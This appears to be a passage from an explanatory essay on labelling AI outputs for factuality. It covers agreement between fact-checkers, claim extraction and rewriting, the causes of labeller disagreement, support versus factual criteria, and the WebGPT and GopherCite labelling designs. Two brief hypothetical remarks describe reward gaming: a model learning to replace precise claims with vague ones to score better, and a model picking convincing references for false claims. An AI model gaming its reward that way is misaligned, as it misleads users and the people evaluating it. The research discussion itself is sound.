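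Much of the gap comes from how each researcher handled the rating scales. PolitiFact's ratings run from "True" through "Half True" to "Pants on Fire", while the Post awards up to four "Pinocchios". According to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same because the two scales do not line up step by step. Lim's draft converted both scales to five grades, merged the three most favourable into one category and the other two into a second, and reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter pointed out that no statement had received the top grade from one organisation and either of the bottom two from the other. Many of the "opposite" ratings were adjacent grades, such as "Half True" and three Pinocchios, that fell into different categories.

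The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose two fact-checkers grade 100 claims from 1 (true) to 5 (false). They give the same grade to 60 claims and differ by one grade on the other 40. Of those 40, five get a 1 and a 2, fifteen get a 2 and a 3, fifteen get a 3 and a 4, and five get a 4 and a 5.

| How a researcher counts agreement | Claims that count as disagreements | Agreement |
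|---|---|---|
| Exact grade | All 40 | 60% |
| Grades 1–3 against grades 4–5 (as in Lim's draft) | The 15 at grades 3 and 4 | 85% |
| Grade 1 against any fault (as in Amazeen's study) | The 5 at grades 1 and 2 | 95% |

Splitting the rating scale in the middle turns uncertainty about borderline claims into outright disagreement between fact-checkers, while splitting it near the end hides most of that uncertainty. Much of the 95% agreement could also be due to chance, because fact-checkers mostly choose dubious statements and will find some fault with nearly all of them.

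A labelling project that wants a true-or-false verdict could collect grades first and report agreement with a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which can penalise disagreements between neighbouring grades less than those between distant ones. It can later merge the grades into true and false and check how much the result depends on where it divides them.

*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is the largest and most reassuring of these comparisons. The researchers used software to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings differed on 228 (30%). Merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False" only reduced this to 26%. The researchers then read the 228 cases and judged just one to be a real contradiction.

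They put 98 of the differences down to the rating systems, since Snopes has extra ratings such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks. Another 57 were not the same claim at all. For example, the software had matched a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021 with a claim that only one person died that day. In 13 cases the fact-checkers had looked at different times. Snopes rated a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack as "Unproven", and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later, citing Snopes's article. (This also shows that the two organisations read each other, so their agreement isn't fully independent.)

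The remaining 59 differences came from what each organisation chose to focus on. When they checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, both knew that members' salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False", but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because members' office budgets had gone up. The only contradiction was over a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include every American.

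Fact-checkers contradicted each other about the facts on only one of the 749 claims, but a labelling project should expect more disagreement, because differences of focus and timing produce different labels even when nobody is wrong about the facts. Excluding the 57 mismatched claims, and counting differences of focus and timing as disagreements along with the contradiction, gives 73 out of 692, or about 11%. Even this probably understates how often labellers would disagree, because fact-checkers can skip a statement that is too vague to rate, while labellers usually have to label whatever the model wrote. Lee and colleagues report that when Marietta and colleagues compared three fact-checkers on broader political questions in 2015, the fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

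### Leaving out claims that nobody can verify

The simplest remedy is to label only the claims that evidence could settle. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built an automatic checker, VeriScore, around this idea. Earlier systems such as SAFE tried to check everything in an answer, even "I am 1000% better" and "*All My Sons* has key themes". VeriScore keeps a claim only if it describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place that readers need to identify it. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Three people judged which system's lists of claims had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and they preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's 93% of the time.

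The filter is less effective at removing claims that lack details. For example, it let through a claim that a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, and labellers could not tell which review this was.

Leaving out unverifiable claims makes the labels more consistent, as the jump in kappa on the MUCH benchmark showed, but it changes what the score measures. Song and colleagues extracted about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence from biographies, 0.9 from answers to prompts that people had given ChatGPT, and 0.03 from short stories. Ignoring the unverifiable parts of a short story does no harm, but in ordinary conversations the user often wants a judgement. If a manager asks whether to end remote work, and the model gives eight correct statistics followed by a badly reasoned recommendation, a score based only on the verifiable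 claims would be perfect.

Training on such a score could make this worse, because precise claims can lower the score while vague ones can't. A model could learn to replace "productivity fell by 18%" with "many companies have had problems". Reporting the share of sentences that the filter removed would at least reveal the change. It would also help to have people judge the removed sentences separately for sound reasoning and sensible advice.

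### Adding labels for claims that are neither true nor false

A project can instead keep every claim and give labellers more options. Niwa and colleagues offered "Unevaluable" for opinions and similar claims, and "Unclear" for garbled ones. They kept either label only if all three labellers chose it. With these options, labellers don't have to mark ambiguous claims as "true", as specialists had to on NewsBench, and the project can record how much of an answer was uncheckable.

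People also disagree about when to use the new labels. Pew's respondents disagreed about what was an opinion, partly along political lines, and Snopes's extra ratings accounted for more of its differences with PolitiFact than any other factor. An extra label also lets a tired labeller avoid checking a technical claim that would take half an hour. Requiring a unanimous vote for an extra label guards against this, but then one labeller who finds a page that seems to support a claim can overrule two who correctly see it as a matter of taste.

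Asking labellers for a reason as well as a label would probably help. A labeller who ticks "Unclear" could name the missing detail or write down the two possible readings. This takes a few seconds and lets the project team see whether they can fix the claim.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

Most projects already rewrite claims to some extent, because a sentence taken out of an answer often makes no sense by itself. For example, "He resigned the following year" needs a name and a date. VeriScore's extractor fills in such details using the user's question, up to three sentences before the claim's sentence, and one sentence after it.

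Deciding how much context to add is harder. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes that a rewritten claim should be clear on its own and add as little as possible. These aims conflict. "John Smith resigned in 1998" is short but fits many people. "John Smith, the Leeds-born chairman of the water company, resigned in 1998" identifies him, but if he was born in Bradford, a labeller may mark the claim as false, even though the model's sentence never mentioned Leeds and might have been correct about the resignation.

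*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) handles ambiguous sentences more cautiously. Its system, Claimify, extracts a claim only when the context makes one interpretation clear, and otherwise drops the sentence. This avoids attributing to the model a claim it may not have made, but the objection to filtering applies again, since an ambiguous sentence can mislead a user even if the scorer discards it.

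Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025), in *Dis2Dis*, edit an ambiguous claim to spell out a reading that the available evidence clearly supports. They propose this as a way to explain the ambiguity to readers, and it could work well for that. Editing claims this way before labelling would be a mistake, because the editor would choose the interpretation after seeing the evidence. For example, "Remote work lowers productivity" would become a correct statement about data-entry workers in India, and labellers would credit the model with a distinction it never made.

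A bad rewrite is also hard to detect from the labels. A language model usually rewrites the claim once, before any person sees it, so every labeller receives the same altered version. They may all give the same label to a claim that the original answer didn't contain. Projects can reduce this risk by showing labellers the original sentence next to the rewritten one and letting them reject the rewrite.

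### Judging a claim while its truth is in dispute

Some claims remain contested even after careful rewriting, because the evidence conflicts. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A labeller can apply this standard without first settling the dispute, by asking whether the evidence available to the model justified its statement.

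This standard would count against the flat statement that remote work lowers productivity, since well-known trials have found opposite effects. It would allow "trials disagree, and the effect seems to depend on the job", whatever later research finds. A model also gains less from guessing confidently on open questions, because a guess that later proves right could still have been negligent when the model made it.

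To apply the standard, labellers need to know the state of the evidence and what a system could reasonably have worked out from it, so it suits specialists better than crowd workers. "Unacceptably likely" is also vague in the sense defined above, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. A one-in-ten chance of error might be acceptable for a film recommendation but far too high for a drug dose. Evans and colleagues envisage institutions that would evaluate AI systems' statements before and after release, and they warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. The standard also doesn't cover pure matters of taste, where there is no falsehood to avoid.

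## Why labellers disagree: slips, different criteria and real ambiguity

Two labellers may give a claim different labels because one of them misread something, because they applied different rules, or because the claim allows both labels. A project that blames every disagreement on carelessness will respond with more checking, which mainly helps with misreadings.

Suppose a model writes that "Ana Ruiz ran the hospital from 2015 to 2019", and two labellers check this against a newspaper profile of her. If they disagree because one of them stopped reading before the last paragraph, which gives her dates, that labeller has made a *slip*. A slip is a label that the labeller would take back if shown the passage they missed or the name they misread.

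Now suppose the profile confirms that she started in 2015 but doesn't mention when she left, while the hospital's website gives 2019. A labeller who uses only the profile will mark the claim as unsupported, and one who also checks the website will mark it as true. Both worked carefully, but they used *different criteria*.

Finally, suppose the profile describes her as acting director in 2015 and director from 2016 to 2019. Whether an acting director "ran" the hospital depends on what "ran" means in the model's answer. This is *real ambiguity*, because a careful labeller who follows the instructions could defend either label.

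One way to tell these cases apart is to show each labeller the other's reasons.

| Cause | Likely reaction to the other labeller's reasons | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One labeller withdraws the label | A second look at the evidence |
| Different criteria | Both keep their labels and cite different rules | A clearer instruction, followed by relabelling |
| Real ambiguity | Each accepts that the other label is defensible | Rewriting the claim or recording both labels |

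### Slips

Long sources make slips more likely. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested a method for tracing unsupported claims back to the step at which a model introduced them. Some of the test claims came from summaries of 22 books with an average length of 118,000 tokens (very roughly 90,000 words). A labeller who finds one clear passage in a book can mark a claim as supported and stop. But "not supported" is only right if no passage in the book supports the claim, so a labeller who misses a page is more likely to mark a supported claim as unsupported than the reverse.

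VeriTrail's automatic checker allows for this. After a verdict of "not fully supported", it searches the texts behind every passage it has just checked, including those where it found nothing relevant, in case it missed something. A project that can recheck only some of its support labels could reasonably start with the negative ones.

Some evidence suggests that human labels also lean towards "not backed by the source". Seo and colleagues re-examined items from 14 datasets whose original labels were split almost evenly between "backed" and "not backed". They removed 159 ambiguous items and corrected 117 labels. The "not backed" group fell from about 870 items to 693, while the "backed" group grew slightly despite the removals. These totals imply that at least about 60% of the corrections changed "not backed" to "backed". Part of the lean could come from the models whose disagreement with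 the original labels prompted the review, if those models label claims as "backed" too readily.

The reviewers also made slips. Two of the five researchers reviewed each of the 344 disputed items, judging whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. Their answers matched on only 52.4% of the items. They then rechecked 171 items where they had disagreed on one of the questions, to correct any disagreements caused by reviewing errors. Each reviewer spent about four minutes per item, so one pass by two people over the 344 items comes to about 46 hours of work. Reviewing all 1,749 items the same way would have taken about 233 hours.

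If slips were random, adding labellers would correct most of them, but some wording misleads many people at once. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. They compared the errors that crowd workers marked with their own more careful labels, and found that the workers were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive answers. The models were weak by current standards, but the finding is about readers, and there is no obvious reason why people would have become immune to a confident tone.

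Assertive wording makes labellers more likely to accept false claims, and a long source makes them more likely to reject supported ones, so a project can't assume that its slips cancel out. Measuring agreement between labellers won't detect the effect of tone either. Rewriting claims in plain, neutral language before labelling might reduce the problem, provided the rewrite keeps any real hedges, since removing "may" from "the drug may cause drowsiness" changes the claim.

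### Two criteria that give different labels

When the two labellers disagreed about when Ana Ruiz left the hospital, one was in effect giving a support label and the other a factuality label. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) wrote these two criteria as formulas and measured how much the choice between them matters. They studied question-answering benchmarks, in which each question has a short reference answer and someone must decide whether a model's longer answer contains an error.

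Let a be the model's answer and R the reference. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives enough evidence for a claim c, R ⊭ c if it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts c. The support criterion flags an answer when

there is a claim c in a such that R ⊭ c.

The factual criterion flags an answer when

there is a claim c in a such that R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific, checkable and false.

The two criteria differ on claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Labellers flag all such claims under the support criterion, but only the specific and false ones under the factual criterion. Here is how the two work when the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris".

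| Model's answer | Support criterion | Factual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Pass | Pass |
| Lyon | Flag | Flag |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Flag | Flag |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | Flag | Pass |

The last answer adds a true detail that the reference leaves out. A model that gives helpful detail will often do this, and it will seem to make things up when judged by the support criterion.

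Errors in the reference cause a different problem. If the reference wrongly gave Lyon as the capital, the support criterion would pass "Lyon" and flag "Paris". The factual criterion, as written, would flag both, "Lyon" because it is false and "Paris" because it contradicts the reference. So even the factual criterion depends on the reference being correct, and the earlier audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that references are sometimes wrong.

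To test the criteria, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three common benchmarks and had three small language models answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers by the factual criterion, starting from the reference and turning to Wikipedia or a web search where the reference wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them independently. The two agreed on 271 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.81.

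The researchers then asked language models to label the same answers under each criterion. The support and factual prompts also differed in layout, so the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each for one judge, GPT-5-mini. The table shows GPT-5-mini's kappa with the person who labelled all 900 answers.

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support criterion | 0.41 | 0.31 |
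| Factual criterion | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The judge's labels depended far more on the criterion it was given than on the layout of the prompt. Switching from the support criterion to the factual one changed its label on 30% of the answers with the short prompts and 34% with the structured ones. Switching between the short and structured prompts changed only 4% of its labels under the factual criterion and 10% under the support criterion.

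Changing the criterion affected a larger model, GPT-5.4, even more. Of the 499 answers the human labeller had passed, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 under the support criterion but only 76 under the factual one. However, it also missed more of the 401 faulty answers under the factual criterion, 47 compared with 4. In a separate check, the researchers removed the extra detail from answers that a judge was labelling under the support criterion. The share of correct answers the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that the added detail caused most of the false alarms.

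Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed. It was already between 0.69 and 0.74 under the support criterion, although the prompt prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The model may have judged truth anyway, but the experiments don't identify the reason. Human labellers could easily do the same. Someone who knows that Paris lies on the Seine may be reluctant to mark that statement as an error, even if the guidelines require it, and would then disagree with a colleague who applies them literally.

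These experiments changed the criterion only for machines, so they show how much labels can change but not how often human labellers disagree for this reason. They also used references of a few words, which make true claims that go beyond the reference unusually common. With a full article as the source, the two criteria would give the same label more often. Even so, two people who both apply the support criterion could reach a very high kappa and still produce poor factuality labels.

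### The same label with different meanings

Labellers can also agree on the general aim but differ over what a label covers, especially when the claim is neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. Published projects differ on this too. In the table, AVeriTeC is a dataset of real-world claims from fact-checking websites, and VeriScore is the checker built by Song and colleagues.

| Situation | VeriScore | VeriTrail | AVeriTeC |
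|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Contradicted | Not fully supported | Refuted |
| The evidence doesn't address part of the claim | Inconclusive | Not fully supported | Not enough evidence |
| The evidence conflicts, with neither side clearly stronger | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Conflicting evidence |

A freelance labeller who moves from one of these projects to another could keep using the old meaning of "inconclusive". Researchers who merge the datasets would also mix the different meanings, even if no labeller had made a mistake.

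AVeriTeC's fourth label, "Conflicting Evidence / Cherry-picking", can cause disagreement even within a single project. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that it combines two decisions, whether the evidence points both ways and whether the claim uses one-sided evidence selectively. Take the claim "burglaries rose by 8% last year", made about a town where they had fallen by half over the previous decade. All the evidence agrees that the figure is correct, but the claim could still be cherry-picked. A labeller looking for conflicting evidence will choose "supported", while one looking for cherry-picking will choose the combined label.

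Automatic systems do very badly on this label. On AVeriTeC and a climate dataset with a similar label, no system scored above 0.22 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of claims with the label that a system finds with how often it is right when it uses the label. Random guessing scored 0.13 to 0.14. This is partly because the label is rare, so systems have few examples to learn from. But systems also have little chance of learning the label if labellers applied two different rules to the examples. Usmanova and colleagues describe a claim about corporate lobbying that labellers marked as conflicting although the recorded evidence covered only one side.

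A project could first ask labellers whether there is credible evidence both for and against the claim, then ask separately whether the claim leaves out something that would change a reader's impression. The second question is harder to answer consistently, so separating them would help keep that inconsistency out of the answers to the first.

According to Usmanova and colleagues, the climate dataset's instructions don't specify whether "supports" means that the evidence establishes the claim or only that the two are consistent. For example, a passage about warming in Greenland is consistent with a claim about warming across the whole Arctic but doesn't establish it, so whether it "supports" the claim depends on which meaning the labeller uses.

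Labellers may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. For part of VeriTrail's test data, Metropolitansky and Larson extracted 560 claims from model-written answers about news stories. Four freelancers saw the nine or ten articles linked to each claim, while one of the researchers could consult the full collection of 1,479. The linked articles were enough to settle 87% of the claims, but the other 13% required a wider search. A freelancer who marked one of those as unsupported would have been right about the linked articles but possibly wrong about the full collection. Metropolitansky and Larson could identify such cases because they recorded which articles each labeller could access. Researchers who give labellers different sources without recording this will mistake these disagreements for carelessness.

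### Ambiguity that remains

Some disagreement remains even when labellers read carefully and use the same rules and evidence. In their review, Seo and colleagues counted an item as mislabelled only if both reviewers accepted the model's reasoning and neither saw anything debatable. They counted it as a model error if both rejected the reasoning and saw nothing debatable. They classed all other items, 9.1% of the collection, as ambiguous and sorted them by main cause.

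| Type of ambiguity | Share of ambiguous items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a full name and the source only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key word has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The labeller has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives 1,000.3 and the statement 1,000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Many of these look like gaps in the rules rather than real ambiguity. The guidelines could specify how much rounding to accept and whether labellers may use common knowledge. These two rules would cover the knowledge and numerical groups, about 30% of the items, if labellers could agree on what counts as common. In the football case, which belongs mainly to the knowledge group, "everyone knows that United are the Red Devils" is the sort of claim people disagree about. A rule on partial names would settle some of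 the contextual group. The linguistic group is closer to the dispute over the acting director, where no general rule would help much.

The category will also contain some leftover slips, because an item that a reviewer misread without noticing would have ended up in the ambiguous group. On the other hand, 9.1% is lower than unselected data would give, because the researchers had first used a language model to read each statement on its own and remove those it judged ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 42% of the examples.

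Ambiguous items distort comparisons between checkers. The clean-up that lowered MiniCheck's rank raised its score from 73.4 to 81.2 out of 100, but raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. On the ambiguous items alone, MiniCheck scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4, while guessing would score near 50.

An item entered the ambiguous group only after a language model had contradicted its original label with plausible reasoning, so models that reason similarly were bound to score badly against those labels. o1's low score therefore doesn't show that it reasons badly about ambiguous text. Seo and colleagues instead attribute the low score to the source datasets settling unclear cases in different ways. Both explanations could be true, and in either case a high score on ambiguous items mostly measures how closely a checker settles unclear cases the way the original labellers did.

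An "inconclusive" label doesn't reliably catch ambiguity, because the labeller has to notice both readings and many people see only one. In the football case, neither reader has any reason to hesitate. Somebody has to compare their labels to find the disagreement, which shows that the item can be read in two ways.

Labellers can also agree that a claim is undecidable. Song and colleagues had three people check the same 50 claims against lists of search results. All three chose the same label for 41 claims. For 15 of those, the label was "inconclusive", usually because no search result addressed some part of the claim. Two of the three agreed on seven more claims, and the remaining two claims had no majority label. The overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.73.

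The researchers also used "inconclusive" for the two claims without a majority. This has little effect with two claims out of 50, but in a larger project it would combine claims that need more evidence to settle with claims where somebody needs to find out why the labellers disagreed.

### Asking labellers to review each other's reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a method for telling labelling errors from legitimate disagreement. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is similar to judging whether a very short source supports a claim. The labellers could give a pair more than one label, and they explained every label they gave. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label.

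The second round separates errors from legitimate variation. If labellers reject their own explanation for a label when they see it again beside the others, the label was probably an error. If a pair has two labels and the labellers who chose them still stand by their explanations, the researchers treat the difference as legitimate variation. A majority vote would have discarded the less common label in both cases.

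In the hospital example, the labeller who missed the last paragraph would read "the final paragraph gives her dates as 2015 to 2019" and withdraw their judgement. The two who disagreed about the acting director would both stand by their explanations, and each might also accept the other's.

The method is weaker at detecting different criteria. A labeller who thinks the job is to go strictly by the profile will reread "the profile doesn't say when she left" and approve it again. The disagreement then looks like legitimate variation, though the project wanted only one of the two labels. The written explanations make this fairly easy to spot, since one refers to the profile and the other to a website, but someone from the project has to read them and decide which rule should apply.

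Labellers might also be too proud to withdraw a label, particularly if colleagues can see who wrote what. If all four misread a sentence in the same way, they will probably approve each other's explanations.

The main drawback is the amount of work involved. The 500 pairs produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements of them, or about four explanations and 15 judgements per pair. Few projects could do this for every claim. It would take much less work to collect ordinary labels first, then ask for explanations only for the claims people disagree on and a random sample of those they agree on.

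### Majority vote, adjudication and keeping every label

Most projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well for independent slips. It doesn't correct a misunderstood instruction, and can make the result worse. Suppose a project wants factuality labels, but its badly written guidelines lead 60% of its labellers to apply the support criterion instead. The last column below covers true claims that the source doesn't mention, for which the support criterion gives the wrong label.

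| Labellers per claim | Wrong majority if each person slips on 10% of claims | Wrong majority if 60% misread the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |

As the project adds labellers, the majority label settles on whichever reading of the instructions is more common among them. Better instructions would correct a mistaken reading immediately and cost less than the extra labels.

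Adjudication sends disputed claims to one more person, usually with the evidence in view. If two labellers each slip on 10% of claims, they will disagree on 18% and share the same wrong label on 1%. An adjudicator who decides 95% of the disputes correctly brings the total error rate to 1.9%. Sending the disputes to an ordinary third labeller would give 2.8%, the same as a majority of three. The adjudicator's advantage here is modest, but an adjudicator who reads the labellers' reasons can also do what a vote can't, which is notice that they are following different rules and report the fault in the guidelines.

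Adjudication only covers disputed claims, so it leaves shared errors in place. It also gives an ambiguous claim a single label that reflects one person's preference. The senior expert who settled disputes on NewsBench may have been right more often than the specialists, but another senior expert might well have chosen a different label for a claim about what "most states" think. Recording which labels came from adjudication, along with the reason, would at least let others challenge them. Huang and colleagues go further and treat every label as open to revision.

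A project can also keep all the labels, as AmbiFC did, and record that three of five people marked a claim as supported. This preserves real ambiguity. A reward model can learn from the proportions instead of treating 3–2 and 5–0 claims as equally certain, and a benchmark can avoid penalising a checker for giving the minority label.

Slips produce splits, just as ambiguity does. If five people each slip independently on 10% of claims, they will disagree on 41% of perfectly clear claims and split 3–2 on 8% of them. A raw split therefore can't be used to measure ambiguity. It becomes more informative if the project first corrects its instructions and lets people withdraw their slips, which requires collecting their reasons as well as their labels.

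For most projects, it seems best to begin with a small pilot in which people explain their labels, and to fix the guidelines before buying labels in bulk. An adjudicator can then settle most of the remaining disputes, and should be allowed to answer "both labels are defensible". A benchmark that needs a single correct answer for each claim could score claims with two defensible labels separately, while training data could keep the proportion of labellers who chose each label.

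## Judging whether a source supports a claim

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering and cited its sources to make labelling easier. As it browsed, the model could copy passages from pages, and the system saved each passage with the page's title and domain name. The model then cited these passages in its answer, so a labeller could check the answer against a few short extracts.

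### The argument for labelling support

The case that Nakano and colleagues made for this design comes down to four premises.

1. The truth of an arbitrary claim is very hard to judge, because the claim may be technical, subjective or vague.
2. It is much easier to judge how well a given set of sources supports the claim.
3. Developers can specify a less ambiguous procedure for judging support, so labellers will agree more often.
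4. If a reliable source supports a claim, the claim is close enough to true for the label to be useful.

The last premise is implicit, but the argument needs it, because otherwise better labels for support would not be better labels for accuracy. (Nakano and colleagues also point out that references let users check answers for themselves, which is useful whatever happens to the labels.)

The claims about metformin and remote work are good evidence that truth can be hard to judge directly. Three empirical questions remain, and their answers can differ: is support easier to judge, do labellers agree about it, and is it a good guide to truth? Support is no easier to judge if the source is a table of chemical reactions that the labeller can't read. Labellers can also find support easy to judge and still disagree, as in the football case, where each reader could find a different answer obvious.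 And even if labellers agree within seconds that a page supports a claim, the claim may be false if the page is ten years out of date.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the link between support and truth. Suppose that labellers judge support perfectly. Let S be the share of claims that the sources support, f the share of those supported claims that are false, and g the share of the unsupported claims that are true. A project that treats its support labels as factuality labels will be wrong on a share

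Sf + (1 − S)g

of all claims. If the sources support 80% of the claims, 5% of those are false, and half of the unsupported claims are true, the error is 4% + 10% = 14%. Hiring more labellers or training them better would not reduce it.

Most of the error in this example comes from true claims that lack a source, and the project could fix many of these errors by finding more sources. False claims that have a supporting source are less common but more worrying in training, because a model can learn to produce them by choosing references that labellers find convincing.

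### How labellers compared two WebGPT answers

WebGPT's labellers saw a question and two answers, each with its references, and had to say which answer was better. Nakano and colleagues broke the job into seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read one answer along with its references.
3. Rate how far to trust each reference that the answer relies on.
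4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the other answer.
6. Compare the answers on several points, including how much unsupported or irrelevant material they contain and how coherent they are.
7. Choose the answer that is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Labellers did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

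In a separate test comparing WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, the researchers removed the references, hired new labellers and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. Although labellers were now judging truth directly, they still needed a rule about dates: an answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all acceptable answers to a question about the current American president.

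Even with references, a comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. The labellers were generally graduates, and OpenAI paid them by the hour to give them less reason to rush.

Very little of this work reached the reward model directly. It learned only from the final choice, which the researchers reduced to "better", "worse" or "equally good". They tried training it to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps mainly served to make labellers look closely before choosing, and even that benefit is uncertain, because for most of the project labellers had to complete every step on only 10% of the comparisons. On the rest they could skip everything except the final choice. (The researchers later made the ratings for unsupported information and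 coherence compulsory.)

Labellers' final choice also depended on qualities other than support. The guidance put unsupported information first, followed by whether the answer addressed the main question, then extra helpful detail, coherence and irrelevance, but left labellers to weigh these up. An answer with one unsupported claim could still win if it was much more helpful. WebGPT's training data therefore contains preferences influenced by support, rather than the clean support labels described in the argument.

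### Two stricter definitions of support

A few months later, a team at DeepMind trained GopherCite, a model that backed each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report that labellers saw the answer, the quotation and the title of the page. Labellers first marked whether the answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation *supported* it. Then they chose which of two answers they preferred. The support judgements had a more direct role than in WebGPT. For the first stage of training, the team used only answers that labellers had marked as both plausible and supported, and they trained the reward model to predict this joint mark as well as the preference.

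Labellers could mark an answer as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They could not use a search engine, and they were not supposed to use their own knowledge to fill gaps in the quotation. But if they happened to know that the answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported, whatever the quotation said.

This rule is sensible for training because it avoids rewarding a model for a falsehood that the labeller has noticed, but it makes the label depend on who gives it. Suppose one labeller in five knows that a well-sourced claim is false. Two labellers who both follow the instructions will agree only 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). GopherCite's evaluations used a majority vote, and a majority of three would reject this claim only about 10% of the time. The rule will catch popular misconceptions that most labellers recognise, but it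 will usually miss errors that only specialists would notice.

The instructions also said that the quotations came from Wikipedia, and told labellers to assume Wikipedia was always correct and to use only the information in front of them. A labeller who spots a mistake in a Wikipedia passage has to break one of these instructions.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives a definition that does not require a statement to be true. It calls a statement s *attributable to identified sources* if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage. The definition applies to s as understood at a particular time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" becomes true only after a certain date.

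Labelling has two stages. In the first, the labeller reads the model's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether the output is understandable. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The reply "He was 25 years old" is understandable, because the labeller can tell from the conversation that it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If nothing in the conversation identified "he", the output would fail at this stage.

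The labeller then sees the source and decides whether it supports all of the information. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source until this point, because readers tend to be charitable and will use it to fill in whatever the output left unclear. Hiding it also makes it harder for labellers to settle on whichever reading the evidence supports.

In the second stage, labellers have to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, and whether the output answers the user's question. Rashkin and colleagues say that measuring factual accuracy would require a separate assessment of source quality.

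### One claim under all three rules

The earlier claim that people with stage 3 chronic kidney disease should not take metformin is too broad under the current American drug label. An undated hospital page, written before the label changed in 2016, might give this advice in almost the same words, and an anonymous blog might repeat it.

| Source and labeller | WebGPT | GopherCite | Attributable to identified sources |
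|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital page; labeller doesn't know the rules changed | Supported | Supported | Yes |
| Hospital page; labeller is a pharmacist who knows they changed | Unclear | Not supported | Yes |
| Anonymous blog; labeller doesn't know the rules changed | Not supported, if the labeller distrusts the blog | Supported, unless the title puts the labeller off | Yes |
| Current drug label; either labeller | Not supported | Not supported | No |

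It is unclear what label the pharmacist would give under WebGPT's procedure, which requires labellers to judge whether the reference is reliable. A hospital page is normally reliable, so the pharmacist has to decide whether one outdated recommendation makes it unreliable for this claim. GopherCite's labellers would struggle to tell the blog from the hospital page because the interface hid web addresses.

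The "according to" test gives the same result for the first three rows because it depends only on the two texts. This makes it the easiest test to apply consistently and a good choice for evaluating a program that compares claims with sources. It would be a poor choice on its own for training a model to give medical advice, because it would reward the model for repeating the old rule.

### Partial support

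Many claims are mostly right, but Rashkin and colleagues' labellers had to answer no unless the source supported the whole claim. In one example, a model gave the opening date of the New York subway as "late 1904", but the source gave only "1904", so "late" was unsupported. In another, a model listed six basketball players as four-time winners of an award, but the source gave four of them only three wins each. In GopherCite, the quotation also had to establish the whole answer.

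An all-or-nothing rule is easy to apply, but it treats one unsupported adjective the same as four wrong players. It also lowers the scores of long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 11 claims has a 57% chance of passing. On such answers, the same model would score 95% if the project counted claims and 57% if it counted whole answers, so the unit matters when comparing results.

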